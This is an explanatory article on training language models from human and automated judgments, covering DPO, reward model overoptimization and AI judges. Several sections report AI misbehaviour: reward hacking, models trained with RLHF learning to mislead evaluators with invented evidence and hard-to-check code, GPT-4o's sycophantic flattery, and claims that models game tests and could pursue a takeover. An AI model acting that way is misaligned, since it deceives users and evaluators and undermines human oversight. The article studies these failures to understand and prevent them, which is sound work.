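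The next update raises the log-probability of the first summary and lowers that of the second, each with a weight of 0.1 · (1 − 0.574) = 0.043. This resembles a score-function update with rewards of 0.043 and −0.043, except that the two summaries come from a file, so the model doesn't have to write anything during training.

The reader's verdict affects the calculation only by determining which summary is labeled y₊. If the reader had preferred the other summary, the labels would be swapped and the loss would be 0.854. Because the verdict is used only as a label, it doesn't need to be differentiable.

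### When the loss looks fine

If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the language model is flexible enough, and the comparisons cover all possible answers, minimizing the DPO loss produces the same policy as reinforcement learning with a perfectly fitted reward model. Real datasets cover only a small fraction of possible answers, so the loss does not fully determine the policy.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the example they were 2 and −1, but −10 and −13 would give the same loss of 0.554, although the preferred summary would then be about 22,000 times less probable than at the start. The lost probability may go to texts that nobody has judged. Matrenok and colleagues describe it as a common problem that training lowers the probabilities of both answers. Even when both answers are better than what the model would write, DPO still pushes the probability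 of one of them down.

The loss for a single pair also keeps falling as the gap widens, so if each pair is judged only once, training can drive the rejected answer's probability towards zero, however close the reader's decision was. Nel lists several variants that address such weaknesses. Identity Preference Optimization adds a term that keeps the policy from becoming too certain, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization uses separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs.

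Matrenok and colleagues developed another way to use separate ratings, which avoids the unknown normalizer by changing the reward. They replace each score with its rank among the starting model's own answers to the same prompt: 0.9 means that an answer scores at least as well as 90% of them. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, so the normalizer has a known value:

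Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, the normalizing constant is about 2,203. The reward formula then gives each answer a target. A top-ranked answer should become 10 times as probable as it was under the starting model, and an average one about one-fifteenth as probable. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's log-ratios and these targets. This requires the starting model to write several answers to each prompt beforehand, so that the program can work out the ranks.

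They tested the method on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases that a solution passes.

| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| Rank-based rewards | 32.7% |

REBEL fits the difference between two rewards instead of the choice between two answers, and SimPO is a version of DPO that doesn't use the starting model. All the methods that learned from better and worse solutions did better than training on the correct solutions alone, which made the model slightly worse. The table includes no policy gradient method, so it doesn't show whether DPO and related methods work as well as reinforcement learning.

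### Copying the best of several attempts

Supervised training on successful outputs is the simplest way to learn from a non-differentiable reward. The model writes several answers, a judge picks the best, and the model trains on it as if a person had written it. If the model writes the correct word, "close", with a probability of 0.665, the best of four summaries contains it 98.7% of the time, so the chosen summaries make a much better training set than unselected ones.

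The judge can be a person, a reward model or a test program, because it only has to choose the best answer. The method discards the other three answers, along with any information about what was wrong with them. Always taking the top-scoring answer also favors answers that the judge overrates.

A softer version picks one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as n grows, the average reward of this method approaches that of the best policy under a KL penalty, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. PPO and DPO aim for the same policy. The proof covers only the selected answers, so it doesn't extend to a model trained on them, which will imitate them only approximately.

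### Nudging the weights

Evolution strategies move the randomness from the words to the parameters. The program adds small random numbers to all the parameters, lets the altered model write a text, and has someone score it. After many attempts, it moves the parameters towards the alterations that scored well:

change in parameters = step size · average of (score · alteration)

Even the language model can be trained without backpropagation. It can also always choose its top-scoring word, because the random alterations provide the variety. Suppose only "close" and "sell" are possible, their scores are 2 and 1, and the alterations add bell-curve noise with a variance of 1 to each score. The altered models then choose "close" 76.0% of the time. If its score rises to 2.1, they choose it 78.2% of the time, so the average reward rises smoothly even though each altered model is deterministic.

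The essay *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* describes this as optimizing a smoothed version of the same objective, with a gradient that isn't an estimate of the ordinary one. The formula is still the score-function estimator, applied to the parameter changes, and it has the same weakness on a larger scale. A single score is used to judge changes to every parameter at once, though most of those changes had nothing to do with the score. With a policy gradient, backpropagation at least computes how each parameter affected the probability of the text.

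### Comments instead of scores

A thumbs-down may leave out some of what a reader thinks of an answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of one answer that is correct but redundant and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, even though they need different corrections.

One method needs no score. It collects answers with written comments on them, puts each comment before the prompt, and trains the model to reproduce the answer that received that comment. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns which kinds of answers receive which kinds of comments. After training, the user puts a favorable comment before the prompt, and the model writes an answer to match.

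In the ideal case, this multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the probability that the answer would earn the comment. Suppose a reader would call a summary "accurate" nine times out of ten if it contained "close" and one time in ten otherwise. Asking for an accurate summary then raises the probability of "close" from 0.665 to 0.947. A KL-penalized policy would reach the same probabilities if its reward were the logarithm of the probability of that comment, with β = 1.

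Luo and colleagues then have the model generate new answers conditioned on favorable comments. The researchers collect new comments on those answers and train the model again. They report that in pilot experiments the method matched or beat both GRPO and supervised training on filtered answers.

*Text2Grad* is closer to the suggestion of striking out individual words. It matches each part of a written critique to the passage it refers to, trains a reward model to score passages, and trains the language model on these scores rather than on the text of the critiques. The study reports better results in summarization, programming and question answering than reinforcement learning with a single score per answer.

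### Whether the model still has to practice

It is odd that so many developers still use reinforcement learning when DPO is available. A reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, so using it to score new answers from the language model can lose information about what people want but cannot add any.

Swamy and colleagues examine reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). The explanation they find best supported is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. It takes little data to learn a simple rule for recognizing a good summary, and reinforcement learning then considers only the policies that do well under some such rule. DPO has to find a good policy among all possible ones, which takes more data. If this is right, reinforcement learning should lose its advantage on tasks where recognizing a good answer is as hard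 as producing one, or where producing one is trivial.

The explanation fits the reason for using human judgments, since a reader can spot the mistake about the pool without being able to write the summary. The claim also depends on the reward model being right about answers unlike those it was trained on. If it isn't, training the policy against it makes the policy worse.

A model can also learn from its own new answers without a policy gradient. It can write two answers, have a person or a reward model choose between them, and train on the choice with the DPO loss. Matrenok and colleagues note that this works with DPO and with their own method, because the formulas hold for texts from any source. Whether the texts should come from the current model is therefore a separate question from whether the update should use the score-function estimator.

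On the first question, the Pong experiments of 2017 and the summarization experiments of 2019 support using fresh material, at least when people judge it. In both cases, the new human judgments added information. The experiments are weaker evidence for training against a reward model that no longer changes.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) describe a case where such practice did harm. They show that SimPO, apart from two practical additions, corresponds to maximum entropy reinforcement learning in the same way that DPO corresponds to the KL-penalized form. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning rewards variety instead of penalizing distance from a starting model. Because SimPO works well on fixed comparisons, they tried the corresponding reinforcement learning with RLOO on the Reddit summaries that OpenAI had used.

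The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and another language model judged their summaries. With the KL penalty, training was stable at the learning rate chosen for that version. At the same rate, with a bonus for variety instead of the penalty, all three models soon raised the reward model's score while their summaries got worse. Lower rates made the smallest and largest models stable, but the smallest improved just as much without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point.

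Each result comes from a single run, so the odd behavior of the middle-sized model may be due to chance. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that the fixed dataset protects SimPO, because a model trained only on existing texts has fewer chances to find outputs that a reward model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues saw a similar failure in 2019, when they added a bonus for variety and their model produced more varied nonsense text.

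## When the judge is wrong, and judges other than people

The score-function estimator multiplies a text's score by the direction that makes the text more probable. Neither factor includes the reason for the score, so a false summary that fools the reader gets the same boost as a good summary with the same score.

Suppose the model writes three kinds of council summary equally often. One correctly says that the council will close the pool. Another wrongly says that it will sell the pool. The third repeats that error and adds an invented quotation from the mayor. A hurried reader approves of 90% of the first kind, 20% of the second and 95% of the third. By the same calculation as for the careless and biased readers, the gradient entries are 0.072, −0.161 and 0.089. Training therefore raises the probability of the third kind the most. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as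 the model occasionally produces such a quotation and readers believe it.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

The error can come from the reward model, which may copy people's judgments badly, or from the people themselves. More comparisons can correct a bad copy, but they can't correct a mistake that people share, as with the biased reader.

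### Overoptimizing a copy of the judge

Tracking real quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and recorded how the gold score changed.

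They used PPO without a KL penalty, and also best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the copy picks its favorite. With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the copy's own score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α reflects the early gains and β reflects how fast the copy's errors cancel them. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently after its peak and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

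The gold score peaked higher when the copy was larger or trained on more comparisons, although copies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model drifted but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

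Part of the gap between the two scores is luck. If the copy's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, the answers with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favor. When quality and error follow bell curves with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. But under these assumptions, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, so the gold score would never fall. Since it did fall, the errors must have followed some other pattern, for instance one where they were largest for unusual answers with high scores.

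Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

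### What more comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much a larger set of comparisons can help. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the KL divergence that training may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that an answer in the dataset is relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm comes from a fact about bell curves: the best of m random draws is on average about σ · √(2 · log m) above the mean. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so at most about 2pM judged answers are relevant to the prompt.

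This growth is extremely slow. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The formula also implies that K, the amount the language model is allowed to drift, should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

In the experiments, the gold judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the copies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score under best-of-n. For the smallest copy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%. The data for this copy are therefore stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly with M than that it follows the exact formula.

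The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalize to new answers, so the theory's good fit is somewhat surprising. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and with fully trained policies to future work.

### Keeping the reward model accurate

The reward model learns from texts that the starting model wrote, but during reinforcement learning the model soon begins to write different ones. If the reward model can't match human judgments perfectly, it will be most accurate on the texts that are most common in its training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of old texts may therefore not produce the best reward model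 for new ones.

They correct for this without asking anyone for new judgments. Before retraining the reward model, the program gives each old comparison the weight

w = (π(y₊) / ρ(y₊)) · (π(y₋) / ρ(y₋))

where π is the current model, ρ is the starting model, and y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected texts. If the preferred summary is now three times as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable, the comparison counts 1.5 times. The program retrains the reward model in this way at intervals during reinforcement learning. On Reddit summaries and chatbot answers, this did better than standard PPO and DPO.

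The weights can become enormous, however. If both summaries have a log-ratio of 5, the weight is about 22,000, and a single careless judgment could outweigh thousands of others. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them less extreme but brings back part of the original error. No weighting can supply judgments on kinds of text missing from the old data.

New human judgments can fill that gap, as they did for the Pong-playing agents of 2017. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining on them can also go wrong. In repeated RLHF, the language model writes the texts that its reward model will learn from next. Standard training ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed.

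Suppose the reward model gives a false summary 0.9, although people would give it 0.3. Once people have judged it, retraining will lower its score and the scores of similar texts. The full gradient includes this effect, which makes the summary worth less than 0.9. PPO omits it and pushes the language model towards such summaries. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse, in which the language model exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the exploitative texts reinforces those errors.

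In their small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, because correcting one score could make another worse. They added an approximation of the missing effect as a penalty, which prevented collapse in the simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter language model. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best setting of its parameters, which deep networks generally don't have.

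Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, leave the reward model unchanged and give less weight to its most fragile verdicts. They assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. If a group of answers averages 1.0 and a poor answer that deserves 0.8 gets 1.1, an error of only 0.3 means that training reinforces the answer instead of suppressing it. For each answer, their program calculates how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip the sign:

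Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A is the advantage, h is the list of numbers the last layer uses to compute the score, and h̄ is the average of h over the group. The program then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.05, an answer with Δ = 0.5 keeps 90% of its advantage and one with Δ = 0.1 keeps half. If Δ is below 0.05, the factor is negative, which reverses the update.

The method had the highest win rate in most of the tests, as judged by a gold reward model. But it measures how narrow a verdict is, not whether the verdict is right, so it has almost no effect on large, stable errors.

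Another approach is to detect hacked answers directly. Reward models often pick up features that accompany good answers but don't make them good, such as length. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train the reward model to compress each answer into numbers that keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers in this compressed form were far from the starting model's answers, while normal answers stayed close. Developers can penalize such outliers or stop training when there are too many. GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, so the method is untested on hacks that GPT-4 would miss.

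### Harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which answers gain probability during training and finds two kinds of scoring error that hardly matter. If a bad answer's score is wrong but still below average, training generally suppresses the answer anyway. If the language model almost never writes an answer, that answer's score has almost no effect.

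Some errors even speed up learning. Suppose the model writes an excellent summary 5% of the time, a mediocre one 60% of the time and a bad one 35% of the time, and their true values are 1, 0.6 and 0. The push on each summary's logit is its probability times its advantage:

| Summary | Probability | Push with true scores | Push if the mediocre summary wrongly scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
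| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.114 | −0.030 |
| Bad | 0.35 | −0.144 | −0.018 |

With the true scores, the mediocre summary gains almost four times as much as the excellent one because the model writes it more often. With the wrong score, only the excellent summary gains. Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, a mediocre answer can delay training for an arbitrarily long time.

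They also tested new measures of reward model quality that account for how harmful each ranking error is. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Whether an error is harmful also depends on what the language model already tends to write.

### When people are fooled

A perfect copy of the gold judge would have solved the problem in all of these studies, but it would not have helped in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

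One model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Another wrote short programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with PPO. The researchers then hired people to judge the outputs. The 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

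| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the evaluators' error rate rose above 50%, the rate expected from tossing a coin.

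The trained model had learned to give more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and the programs often passed them all. The evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

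In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on the official answers and the full test suites, and the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This indicates that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. In the main programming experiment, the reward came from two simple tests that imitated the evaluators' habits, so that result shows what happens when a program copies human shortcuts.

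The models were small, and people with more time would probably catch more mistakes. But raters in RLHF normally work under time pressure, and a developer who checks a few outputs by hand may be misled in the same ways they are.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and had to start withdrawing it on April 28 because users' approval had misled the company. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

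The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An honest answer gets 1.0 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70, even though the ratings are the same.

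OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The same update included several other changes, and the company found that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. The thumbs ratings therefore probably contributed, but no experiment isolates their effect. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer feels at the time, before they know whether the advice will turn out well.

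The checks before the release had the same weakness as the reward. A small share of users tried the new version in a trial and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. If flattery raises both the reward in training and the approval in the trial, the trial can't reveal the problem. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the measurements look good.

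### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, has drawn a much darker conclusion about training for high scores. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals with nobody able to stop them. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), he puts the risk for the coming year at about 10%.

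Christiano argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, according to Field's (2026) summary in *'Sock puppets'*. He also said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they believe the evaluator wants, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If so, good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

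The experiments with human evaluators support the premise that training for approval can teach a model to game its judge. They don't show a system that pursues goals of its own or resists control, so the argument that such gaming could lead to an AI takeover also depends on assumptions about the goals and abilities of future systems.

OpenAI's response to the sycophantic update, written a year and a half before the lectures, was more optimistic. The company treated a badly chosen reward as a fault that developers can find and correct with better signals, broader tests and more attention to what testers notice. The control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this view where correct answers exist, because a better reward largely removed the problem.

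Christiano accepts part of this. He said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The disagreement is mainly about how long judges can keep up with the models they grade. The case for optimism is weakest for work that takes an expert days to check, because developers would have no quick way to get correct answers for testing the judge.

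### Which obstacles remain without a human judge

Human judges can be slow, expensive and easy to fool, so developers now also use programs, other AI models and written lists of criteria. The table compares these judges by the three obstacles to differentiation.

| Judge | Is the score flat or does it jump? | Can a computer differentiate the scorer? | Is the text a random draw? |
|---|---|---|---|
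| Person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program check | Yes | No useful derivative | Yes |
| AI judge that writes a grade | Yes | Only in part, and only with access to the network | Yes |
| Written criteria | Yes, in smaller steps | Depends on who applies them | Yes |

A program check, like BLEU, has code that anyone can read but gives no usable gradient. An AI judge is a neural network, but if it writes "7 out of 10", it samples the grade from its vocabulary, which blocks the gradient a second time. Averaging all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, would give a smooth score. The last column is the same for every judge because it depends on the model that writes the text.

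### Tests, answer keys and proof checkers

Program checks include answer keys for mathematics problems and unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Training with these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checks are inexpensive to run and consistent, and an invented statistic or a confident tone doesn't affect their results.

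Tests catch only the errors they cover. If the only test for a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 passes. In one example from Wen and colleagues, an incorrect program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator had thought of but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but was easier to recognize as wrong. Shang and colleagues point out that checking against an answer key usually leaves out the intermediate steps and can misjudge an answer because of how it is written.

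A right-or-wrong verdict also doesn't rank correct solutions. If four of eight attempts reach the right number, three by sound reasoning and one by a lucky guess, GRPO gives all four the same advantage. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for correct solutions that resemble an expert's. For each solution, the program backpropagates the ordinary next-word loss through the model's last layer only. The closer the resulting gradient is in direction to the one for the expert's solution, the larger the bonus. The bonus is another score, so the language model still learns from it by policy gradient.

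The method improved results on competition mathematics, but it is biased toward the expert's approach. In six problems that the researchers examined, correct solutions that used this approach had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for correct solutions that used other approaches. Training this way rewards a model more for repeating a textbook proof than for finding a new one.

Partial credit, for example for passing some of the tests, is meant to make the reward more informative. Shang and colleagues show that it can backfire when the model is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones, which is the same problem as with the mediocre summary.

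Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest program checks. They verify every logical step, so a persuasive argument with a gap fails. They can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, no whole number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, so if someone accidentally writes a theorem about such numbers, any conclusion about them has a valid proof. A model that trains on such statements can earn full reward for proofs that establish nothing of interest. People, or another judge, still have to check the statement.

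### AI judges and rubrics

Unit tests can't measure whether a story is moving or a research plan is sensible, but an AI judge can at least estimate this, and it is fast enough to grade every answer in a training run.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how reliable such a judge is. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories, and the same kind of model graded them. In a second task, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and graded plans for AI safety experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and its scores were treated as correct.

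The expert's score rose at first, but overoptimization set in within a few hundred training steps. The researchers stopped training when the expert's score began to fall, to measure the best result this judge could give. For the stories, training had by then achieved only 8% of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, and for the plans only 39%. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 gradings.

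A rubric, or list of criteria, gives the judge more guidance. One for the council summary might award two points for saying that the council will close the pool, one for giving the reason, two for containing no invented facts and one for keeping to two sentences. This breaks a vague question about quality into smaller ones that are easier to answer and check. It also creates a new way for a bad summary to score well. Qualities missing from the list don't affect the score, so a clumsy, confusing summary could get all six points.

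Ye and Benton had a strong model write rubrics from the expert's comments and rewrite them during training. For the stories, this raised the gain to as much as 35% with about 3,000 expert gradings. Almost all of that improvement came by the end of the first rewrite. Later, the judge gave nearly every story close to full marks, which leaves little difference between answers for training to use. For the plans, the rubrics did no better than the original grading instructions.

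Retraining the judge worked much better than rewriting its instructions. When the judge learned to reproduce the expert's full written assessments of recent stories, training achieved about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings than direct training, and the full gain with 3 times fewer gradings. For the plans, it achieved the full gain with 10 times fewer gradings. A judge that learned only the expert's numerical scores led to overoptimization sooner. The written assessments evidently contain information missing from the scores, though a human expert's comments may be shorter and less consistent than Claude's.

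An AI judge can also overlook the same things as the people whose preferences it learned from, or as the model it grades. These experiments couldn't show what the expert itself overlooked, because its scores were the standard for everything else.

### What people still judge

The share of judging that people still do depends on the measure. By number of scores, it has been small since the 2017 experiments, where the reward model did nearly all the scoring. In Ye and Benton's work, from Anthropic and its fellowship program, Claude supplied even the "expert" feedback.

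OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update describes the training of a commercial product in more detail. People or existing models write ideal answers for the supervised stage. The reward in the next stage combines signals about whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. Only the last of these has to come from people's reactions. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it weights these signals, so the account doesn't show how much of the reward depends on human ratings. Lambert's textbook describes a training process in which human preferences still have their own stage.

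People also influence models in ways that a count of their ratings leaves out. They write many of the tests, reference answers and rules that the automatic judges apply, and OpenAI's expert testers try each new model before its release. For tasks that no program can check, Ye and Benton still treat good human judgment as the standard, but one too scarce to apply to every answer. At ten minutes per story, the 3,000 expert gradings in their rubric experiment would take a person about 500 hours. Direct training, with roughly 50 times as many gradings, would take about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.
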